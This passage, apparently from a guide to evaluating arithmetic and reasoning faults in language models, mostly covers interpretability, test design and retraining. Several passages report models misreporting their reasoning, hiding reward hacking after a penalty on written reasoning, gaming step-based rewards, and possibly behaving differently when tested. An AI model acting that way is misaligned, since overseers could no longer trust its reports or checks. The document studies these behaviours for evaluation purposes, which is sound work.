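The two methods should also go wrong differently. If the estimate for 36 + 59 were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. A student who forgets to carry gets 85 as well, so this answer can't separate them. A sum with nothing to carry can:

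| Item | Correct | Schoolbook, carry forgotten | Two paths, estimate too low | Two paths, estimate too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 105 |
| 34 + 51 | 85 | 85 | 75 | 95 |

These are predictions from the description of the two paths, and Lindsey and colleagues did not report such errors.

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its explanation after the answer. Steps written before the answer can be more informative, because the model reads them as it continues and they can affect the result. But they can also be made up to fit an answer. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the same research, describes a harder problem for which the researchers gave the model an expected answer to check. The model wrote a justification for an incorrect solution, while the trace of its internal computation showed it working backwards from the suggested answer. Without that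 answer, it wrote that it was using a calculator when it was guessing.

An evaluator without access to the internals can test whether the written steps affect the answer by editing one and letting the model continue. If changing 6 + 9 = 15 to 6 + 9 = 14 makes the final answer 94, the model is using that step. If the answer stays at 95, the model may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the mistake. The text it writes next may show which.

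### Training can change what a model writes

Training a model on a grader's verdicts, for example by penalising correct answers with flawed working, may teach it to write acceptable steps without changing its procedure. An accident at Google involving *reward hacking* provides evidence of this. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests.

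Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of the shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% is the drop in how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

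This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. The model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts at the end, so the written reasoning still had some use. But an evaluator who relies on written steps should find out whether training ever rewarded or penalised their content.

Changes in how models reason may also make their written steps less informative. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps.

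### Switching off parts of a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains thousands of *neurons*, small units that each compute a number from the text so far and pass it on. To find out which neurons matter for a task, researchers change their values while the model is running and see how this affects its answer.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used *activation patching* on four models, mainly Llama3-8B. For the problem 226 − 68, they first ran the model on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, and recorded its internal values. Then they ran it on 226 − 68 but replaced one component's value with the recorded one. If this made the correct answer, 158, less likely or the other problem's answer, 38, more likely, that component helped produce the answer. They repeated this for each component and averaged the effects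 over many problems.

In the layers that produced the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to answer most problems correctly. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each neuron responded to different pairs of numbers. One responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range more likely. Others responded to the remainder after division by some number, or to particular digit patterns. Each neuron's rule is too crude to solve a problem alone, but many of them together make 158 more likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*, and sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types.

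They then switched off all the neurons of one type by setting their values to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. It did not fall further because other rules still supported the right answer and some neurons did not respond to every problem they should have. Choosing neurons to suit each problem had a larger effect. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even in early versions of the model saved during training.

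This complicates diagnosis because such a model may have no bug that anyone can state briefly. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on problems to which too few rules applied, but the problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right. Total support for the correct answer was slightly weaker in the failures. A model could therefore give the same wrong answer every time even though no simple rule predicts it. The errors would look like slips until the evaluator repeated the items.

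### What internal evidence can confirm

Switching off a component and seeing the answer change is stronger evidence than seeing that the component was active, because it shows that the component affects the result. Researchers can go further and predict the new answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They found *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, for Dallas, Texas and state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model was working out the state first and then its capital, although the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside these two steps.

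In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether models use the same arithmetic neurons when the wording changes. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as arithmetic expressions, word problems and Python code, and identified a set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the values of those neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the values of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

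Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format mostly come from the shared neurons being in the wrong state, rather than from the model using different neurons. That would explain why a model can fail a word problem whose arithmetic it can do. But the successful run may already have computed the answer by the time these neurons act, so transplanting their state could supply the answer without fixing what went wrong. The experiment therefore provides better evidence that the neurons control the answer than it does about why the first attempt failed.

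Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read information from a model's internal activations. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models two labels with different values, separated by filler text, and asked for the first value. On trials where Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance, so the right value was often still present in the activations but not used in the answer.

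A wrong answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model never had the right value. In this task, at a longer distance, repeating the correct value close to the question raised the score from 0 to 399 out of 400, so an item with the value repeated is a good control. The result also shows that finding the steps of a correct procedure inside a model with a probe doesn't prove that the model's answers depend on them.

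### The cost of looking inside

Patching every neuron separately takes a lot of computation. Llama3-8B has about 14,000 neurons in each of the 16 layers that Nikankin and colleagues examined in detail, so testing each one on 100 problems would take more than 22 million runs for a single operation. Naganna and colleagues used a faster approximation, which can miss neurons that matter, to choose 2,000 candidates per layer. Patching only those still requires 3.2 million runs for each operation and format.

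Interpreting the results takes skill and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues built an imperfect replacement for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 30 million features and traced how those features affect each other. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. They checked their conclusions by changing features in the original model, and they consider the effects on its output the most important test.

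Researchers also define the categories themselves. Nikankin and colleagues looked for patterns they could recognise, and acknowledge that the model may use others. When Naganna and colleagues classified the shared neurons separately in each format, only 31% on average fell into exactly the same categories in all three, although the categories overlapped considerably. This work requires access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't give to outside evaluators. For most evaluations, it makes sense to start with the model's answers and examine the internals only when the answers leave an important question open.

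### Turning a mechanism into new items

Knowing how a model might work internally can help an evaluator choose which inputs to try. Language models write numbers from left to right, so they must write the first digit of a sum before the digits that determine whether anything carries into it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that models handle this by looking only one digit ahead. This strategy works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for adding more than two.

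For 257 + 338, a model using this rule starts with the hundreds and checks the tens for a carry. The tens add up to 8, which can't reach 10 even with a carry from the units, so the model correctly writes 5 and goes on to get 595. For 257 + 348, the tens add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the units. If the model writes the hundreds digit without including that carry, it will get 505 instead of 605. This is the kind of close carry error that Bie and colleagues found in larger models. The first sum is a good control for the second because it also requires a carry from the units.

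The rule also suggests trying sums of three numbers. With two numbers, looking one column ahead is inconclusive only when that column adds up to 9, which happens for 10% of random digit pairs. With three, the carry from the right can be as large as 2, so totals of 8, 9, 18 and 19 are inconclusive. These totals occur for 20% of random digit triples.

Longer chains of carries are far rarer. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) gives 55555 + 44445 as the most unusual case in five-digit addition, because a carry passes through every column. The paper puts such cases at 0.002% of additions, but counting all pairs of five-digit strings gives 0.0045%. At either rate, randomly chosen items will rarely include one, so the evaluator should add such cases deliberately.

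Examining a model's internals can also reveal unexpected places to test a procedure. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the year in a journal citation. The journal's volume number ended in 6, and the year before its founding ended in 9. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A fault in that feature might therefore cause wrong dates as well as wrong sums, so an evaluator could include citations among the test items.

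### When the evidence conflicts

Researchers should judge what a model does on a given kind of input by its answers to well-chosen items. If two procedures would give the same answers, experiments that change the model's internals can distinguish between them. Researchers should treat procedures inferred from written steps or probes only as candidates until one of those tests supports them.

| Conflict | Provisional conclusion | Next test |
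|---|---|---|
| The steps describe correct borrowing, but the answers repeatedly match Borrow-Across-Zero | The model has the bug, whatever it writes | Edit a step and see whether the answer changes |
| The steps contain a fault, but the answer is right | The fault may be a slip, a bug that this item doesn't expose, or a story | Ask a question on which the written fault would change the answer |
| Changing the internals supports a shortcut, but every answer is right | The shortcut may be producing false corrects | Write items on which the shortcut should fail |
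| A probe finds the right value, but the answer is wrong | The model may have the value and fail to use it | Repeat the value near the question |
| The internals point to one bug, but the wrong answers fit another | The account of the internals is incomplete | Predict the effect of switching off the supposed cause |

If the conflict remains after these tests, the evaluator should record the procedure as unknown and publish the conflicting results. For example, a model that passes every item on which a shortcut should fail may have a second method that it uses on those items. Switching off the neurons behind the shortcut would help check this. If the model does have a second method, it should still get those items right but fail some of the ordinary ones.

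## Testing the diagnosis on new inputs and after retraining

A wrong diagnosis can still fit the answers it was based on, either by luck or because a procedure the evaluator didn't list gives the same answers. To check a diagnosis, the evaluator can use it to predict the model's answers to new kinds of items, writing the predictions down before running the test.

### Predicting answers in advance

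Suppose a model's answers to three-digit subtractions point to Borrow-Across-Zero. The obvious rival explanation is that the model simply fails more often on harder items. To tell the two apart, the evaluator needs easy items that trigger the bug and hard items that don't:

| New item | Correct | Borrow-Across-Zero | "Harder items fail more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 − 3 | 99 | 9 | Probably right |
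| 86,413 − 27,958 | 58,455 | 58,455 | Probably wrong |
| 5,003 − 1,247 | 3,756 | 1,866 | Probably wrong |

The long subtraction needs four borrows, none of them across a zero. In the last row, we would expect an error under either explanation, so a wrong answer alone wouldn't distinguish between them. The specific answer 1,866 would still be good evidence for the bug.

An evaluator can also compare the diagnosis with the difficulty rule using only whether each answer is right or wrong. Let *q* be the predicted probability that the model gets an item right, and let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The average of (*q* − *y*)² over all items is the *Brier score*, and lower is better. Suppose 20 of 40 new items trigger the bug, and the two halves are equally hard, so the difficulty rule gives the model a 50% chance of getting each item right. The diagnosis gives it a 5% chance on the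 triggering items and 95% on the others. If the model gets 18 of the triggering items wrong and 19 of the others right, the diagnosis scores 0.07 and the difficulty rule 0.25. If the items vary more in difficulty, the evaluator can fit the difficulty rule to earlier answers, for example by the number of digits and borrows. It is best to decide before the test what result would lead to dropping the diagnosis.

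Looser patterns, such as "fails on long questions", need the same check, because anyone who tries enough properties will find some that go with errors by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 160 questions about renewal codes in linked tables. It answered 102 correctly. Its error rate was 65% when getting from a project to its code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. The researchers looked for patterns in half of the questions and checked them on the other half. They also shuffled each property's labels across the questions to see how large a difference chance could produce. The gap in error rate between three-lookup and one-lookup questions was 67 percentage points in the first half and 48 in the second, so the pattern held up.

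In several errors, the model named an intermediate entry instead of following the chain to the end. An evaluator could take "stop before the last lookup" as a candidate procedure and record the intermediate entry as the predicted answer to each new question.

### Planting known faults

Successful predictions support one diagnosis, but they don't show how often an evaluator using the same items would miss a fault or find one that isn't there. Measuring these error rates requires models whose faults are already known.

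One way to make models with known faults is to take a model that subtracts correctly and train copies of it on a faulty procedure's answers, such as 98 for 305 − 117. Other copies are trained on the same problems with the correct answers, since extra training alone might change a model's behavior. After confirming on separate items that each fault took hold, the evaluator gives all the copies to a tester who doesn't know which is which. This is mutation testing with trained models in place of programs. The *detection rate* is the share of planted faults that the tester identifies, and the *false accusation rate* is the share of sound models in which the tester reports a fault. Planting a few faults that aren't on the candidate list shows whether the tester records an unknown procedure or blames a listed bug.

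Estimating both rates takes a fair number of models. If the tester accuses none of 20 sound models, the false accusation rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 sound models with no accusations.

False accusations matter most when faults are rare. Suppose one model in ten has the bug and the items detect it 90% of the time. With a false accusation rate of 25%, only 29% of the accused models have the bug. That share rises to 83% if the false accusation rate is 2%.

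Very little published work does this for faulty procedures in language models. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) comes close. It describes models that researchers deliberately trained to show one of three known reasoning faults, in order to validate measures meant to detect them. For the healthy controls, the researchers trained a small open model on 5,000 sound worked solutions for each of three tasks, including calendar arithmetic. They acknowledge that they cannot be certain that a control's reasoning is healthy. This is less of a problem for subtraction, because the evaluator can test a control on as many trigger items as necessary.

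A false diagnosis can lead to a repair that harms a sound model. An example comes from the neighbouring field of detecting *backdoors*, which are hidden faults that someone has planted in an image classifier and that a particular pattern in the image sets off. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports that a backdoor detector raised 12 false alarms when run on 48 clean models. The automatic repair that followed each alarm lowered the model's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average.

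Repantis and colleagues also measured both kinds of error, but in simulated data instead of trained models. When no real pattern existed, their procedure still reported at least one in 2.6% to 8.5% of runs, depending on the set-up. When they planted a property that raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, the procedure confirmed it less than 10% of the time. The confirmation rate reached 80% only when the planted difference was between about 36 and 47 points. Each half of their data had at most 80 questions, so a clean result from a test of that size is weak evidence against moderate faults.

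The materials for planting arithmetic bugs in models already exist. Chen and colleagues point out that people could train models on the faulty working that their library produces. But a model trained on thousands of answers from a single bug may follow it more consistently than a model that picked up a fault by accident, so detection rates are probably higher for planted faults than for accidental ones.

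### Equal scores, different procedures

Some of the best evidence for testing on new kinds of input comes from language models that are now obsolete. In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were using shortcuts. The broadest shortcut is to answer yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This gives the correct answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the first sentence becomes "The actor was paid by the judge". Two narrower shortcuts also require the shared words to form either an unbroken sequence or a complete grammatical unit in the first sentence.

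The usual training set, MNLI, did little to train models out of the broad shortcut. Of its 392,702 examples, 2,158 supported the shortcut and 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second did not, so a model could label them correctly using another shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues wrote a test called HANS with 30 templates, half of them for items on which the shortcuts give the right answer and half for items on which they don't. Each template produced 1,000 items. The researchers then tested four models, including Google's BERT, an early transformer:

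| Model | MNLI test | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1–3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1–2% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2–11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 4–16% |

The ranges cover the three shortcuts, and guessing would score 50% on HANS. Difficulty can't explain this pattern, because online workers did about equally well on HANS whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), whereas the models failed almost exclusively on items where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. The workers did find HANS harder than MNLI, scoring 76% overall, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study.

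In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI items, and any two gave the same answer 93% of the time on average. On HANS items that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Depending on the run, someone who had trained BERT only once could have concluded that it ignores word order or that it often takes word order into account.

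Later work suggests that these were distinct kinds of solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the models that did well on the word-overlap items and those that failed lie in separate basins. This roughly means that gradually changing the weights of a model in one group into those of a model in the other produces intermediate models that perform worse than either.

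D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the problem is widespread. They call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-back data. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people infect others and *D* is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early infection data can be used to estimate only that difference. The growth rate is 0.3 per day both when β = 1.3 and *D* = 1 and when β = 0.4 and *D* = 10, but about 3% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. Telling the two cases apart early on requires other information, such as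 how long patients stay infectious.

D'Amour and colleagues retrained neural networks with different random seeds, confirmed that the scores matched, and then tested the copies on unusual inputs. Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a camera type missing from their training data than on the standard test.

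They also trained 100 versions of BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. The correlation between a model's tendency to link "she" to a profession and the real share of women in that profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

Retraining can help an evaluator find the source of a fault. In the 100 BERT models, accuracy on one group of passive sentences never rose above 4%, which suggests that the fault comes from the training data, the starting model or both. On subject-object swaps, some runs did far better than others trained on the same data. A developer could keep one of the better runs, but should retest it on fresh items, since part of its lead may be luck.

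### What newer studies find

Recent experiments show the same thing in more detail. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on the bracket task from the first section, in which counting brackets and checking how they nest fit all the training data. Every model reached at least 99% on held-back strings of the ordinary kind. On strings where the rules disagree, most models fell into a counting group or a nesting group, but a small third group answered yes whenever the string began with an opening bracket:

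| String | Counting | Nesting | Opening bracket first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `())` | No | No | Yes |
| `)(` | Yes | No | No |
| `())(` | Yes | No | Yes |

An evaluator who tested only `)(` would have classified the third group as nesting. The rule those models followed on the new strings can't have been the one they used on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that the models learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they were trained on. Even a perfect diagnosis of how such a model handles ordinary strings would give wrong predictions for new ones.

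The researchers also tried to predict each model's rule from its internals, using only ordinary strings. They examined *attention heads*, components that determine which parts of the input a model draws on. In some models, a head's attention differed between positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones and other positions. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, and including the heads made predictions more accurate than using the training settings alone.

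The researchers tested these heads by switching them off and found, surprisingly, that some had been working against the nesting rule. A head's effect on ordinary strings was also only weakly related to its effect on new ones. Interventions are still the better evidence of what causes an answer, but this result suggests that the causes may change when the inputs do.

For larger models, the evidence favors basing predictions on components with a known causal role. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used such components to predict whether a model's answers would be correct. On unfamiliar inputs, these predictions were better than those based on internal features chosen without regard to causal role.

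*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reports mixed results for code. Scores are the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen correct case above an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Qwen3-Coder, switching to a different programming language lowered an ordinary probe's score from 0.76 to 0.67, while the causal methods fell only to 0.73. For gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, every trained method lost between 0.07 and 0.12. When only cases from the same problem were compared, all the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder scored about 0.62. The causal methods' advantage therefore seems to come from detecting which problems are hard for the model, which is why a difficulty baseline is worth having.

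Retraining doesn't always make much difference. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds across more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and 90% of the gaps were no larger than 0.16. The phenomena with the largest gaps also tended to have low accuracy, so retraining is most worthwhile for those phenomena.

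Finished models from different companies can also score similarly on one test and differ on another. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the leading models of the time did similarly well on multi-step reasoning. Their scores for resistance to flattering or agreeing with the user ranged from 0.25 for xAI's Grok 4 to a perfect 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1, and their scores for consistency under rewording ranged from 0.50 to 1.00.

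Some tests have failed to predict how models behave on new inputs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested whether image models that happened to resist small changes to one set of pictures also resisted them on a second set. The correlation between the two sets was at least 0.97 for handwritten digits, but it fell as low as 0.31 for the Mars Frost dataset, where picking the best model on one set was a poor way to get a good model on the other.

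Rewording a question can change the result. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks and found an average gap of 74.7 percentage points between the highest and lowest accuracy under different valid wordings of the same problems. Because this gap compares extremes and grows as more wordings are tried, an ordinary rewording should matter much less. Still, a diagnosis based on a single wording may reflect that wording rather than the model's general procedure.

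The closest evidence on real use comes from *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026). It compared models trained on requests from one group of users with models trained on requests like those in the test. When the test requests came from a different group of users or a different region, the mismatched models lost 88% of head-to-head comparisons and won 1% or 2%. When the requests came from a different period, they lost 44% and won 37%. Each of the three models had at most 14 billion parameters. None of these studies follows a named bug from a diagnostic test into everyday use, which would be the most useful evidence.

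### Repairing the fault

Once an evaluator has found a bug, the obvious repair is to train the model on items that expose it. The model may then learn the correct procedure, or only how to answer items that look like the training items.

McCoy and colleagues tried this with HANS. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the same 30 templates to MNLI, about 8% of its original size. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. To find out what BERT had learned, they repeated the training five times, leaving out six of the templates each time, and tested the model on the ones it had missed. The table compares some of the results with BERT's original scores and with the range across the 100 models in the follow-up study:

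| Template left out of training | Right answer | Original BERT | Range, 100 models | After partial repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | No | 0% | 0–66% | 100% |
| "Unless the senators ran, …" implies they ran | No | 50% | 14–70% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran, …" implies he ran | Yes | 100% | 81–100% | 3% |
| "The athlete who the judges saw …" implies they saw him | Yes | 98% | 94–100% | 20% |
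| Passive sentence, roles kept | Yes | 100% | 99–100% | 0% |
| Passive sentence, roles reversed | No | 0% | 0–4% | 0% |

The repair went too far. In the first two rows, BERT got a kind of item right that the new training data did not contain. In the next two, it answered "no" for "because" sentences as well as "unless" sentences, so it now got the "because" sentences wrong, although it had previously got them right. These changes are much too large to attribute to chance in a single run.

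The passive sentences are the clearest case of a patch. When all the passive items in the added data had the same answer, whether yes or no, BERT got every passive item with the opposite answer wrong. It seems to have learned one answer for all passive sentences.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the fully repaired BERT on other researchers' items, which involved comparisons such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. On items where word overlap misleads, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The repair therefore helped on new items, but much less than one would expect from BERT's perfect score on HANS.

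A retest should use items built separately from the repair data, with different wording and structure as well as different numbers. It should include items that the model answered correctly despite the old bug, since a repair can break those. Suppose a developer retrains a model on hundreds of problems like 305 − 117. The model might learn to change every middle zero to a 9 and reduce the hundreds digit, whether or not the problem requires borrowing. It would then answer 309 − 104 with 195 instead of 205, a new error that a retest made up only of borrowing problems would miss.

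### Penalising flawed solutions

Another approach is to change the reward so that a model no longer earns full marks for a correct answer with faulty working. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *FAPO*, using reinforcement learning on mathematics. They found that ordinary training improved a model's accuracy, but the share of its correct solutions that were flawed stayed at around 30%.

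In FAPO, a sound solution with the right answer earns 1, a flawed solution with the right answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and training favors those that earn more than the average of the eight. Early on, the model might produce one sound solution, two flawed ones and five wrong answers. The average is then −0.5, so training encourages the flawed solutions. Later, with five sound solutions, two flawed ones and one wrong answer, the average is 0.5, so training discourages them. The switch happens automatically once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers.

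A second, smaller model with 4 billion parameters decides which solutions are flawed. On a set of correct answers with known labels, it found 91.4% of the flawed solutions, and 87.5% of those it flagged really were flawed. The results for Qwen2.5-32B, with ordinary training and with FAPO, were as follows:

| Test | Correct answers, ordinary | Correct answers, FAPO | Flawed share of correct, ordinary | Flawed share of correct, FAPO |
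|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The shares of flawed solutions come from another language model, Qwen3-32B, which had also labeled the training data for the smaller model. FAPO may therefore have taught the model to avoid the flaws that Qwen3-32B detects. Ding and colleagues also checked 20 correct solutions per test by hand. They found flaws in 15 of 60 after ordinary training and 9 of 60 after FAPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

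The rise in correct answers is more reassuring, because tidier working alone would not produce it, but it doesn't show that any particular bug has gone. To test that, an evaluator would have to identify bugs before training and retest afterwards on items where the buggy and correct procedures give different answers.

Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the proportion of steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write only its highest-confidence steps and skip the rest. Its accuracy improved at first and then stalled. As with Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning, the training made the model's writing less informative.

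### Leaked items

A model that has memorised the leaked item 305 − 117 might answer it correctly but still give 97 instead of 187 for 406 − 219. An item can leak through publication, or when a developer uses it to repair the model and forgets to remove it from the retest.

One way to look for leaks is to show a model the beginning of an item and see whether it completes the rest word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines how tests of this kind can raise false alarms and miss real leaks. It cites a 2025 paper by Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues, who warn that a model may complete a text verbatim without having been explicitly trained on it. A model might also have learned an item's answer without being able to reproduce the question. A check that suggests a leak is therefore a reason to write new items, but the old items may have leaked even if the check finds nothing.

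Keeping one family of items private and using it only for final retests is safer. Each time a developer adjusts the model in response to a family's results, that family becomes a little more like training data, even if no item leaks. Models may also behave differently when they detect that an input is a test, so test items should resemble the requests the models normally receive.

### What to report

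A published diagnosis should give readers enough to judge how likely it is to be wrong. Here is what an evaluator might report for an imaginary model that sometimes follows Borrow-Across-Zero:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates considered | The correct procedure, three bugs, two combinations and "unknown procedure" |
| Items | Ten triggering items and ten controls, each asked 20 times, with the exact answers and the program that generated the items |
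| Trigger rate | 4.0% of random three-digit subtractions, 44.5% if the top number has a zero in the middle, none with two digits |
| Advance predictions | Brier score of 0.07 on 40 new items, compared with 0.25 for the difficulty rule |
| Detection rate | Found 18 of 20 planted faults and accused 1 of 20 sound models |
| Undiagnosed share | 12 of 82 wrong answers on triggering items (15%) |

If the test items have to stay private, the evaluator can publish a sample and describe how the rest were made. After a repair, the evaluator should report retest results separately for items that used to trigger the bug and items that didn't.

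The report should also state the input distribution behind each trigger rate, so that readers can estimate how often the bug would affect them. If one request in 50 is a random three-digit subtraction, and the model follows the bug on 37% of the inputs that trigger it, the bug will cause wrong answers to about 3 in every 10,000 requests. In a program that calculates change from $5.00, nine in ten possible amounts require borrowing across a zero, so the same bug would make about a third of the answers wrong.
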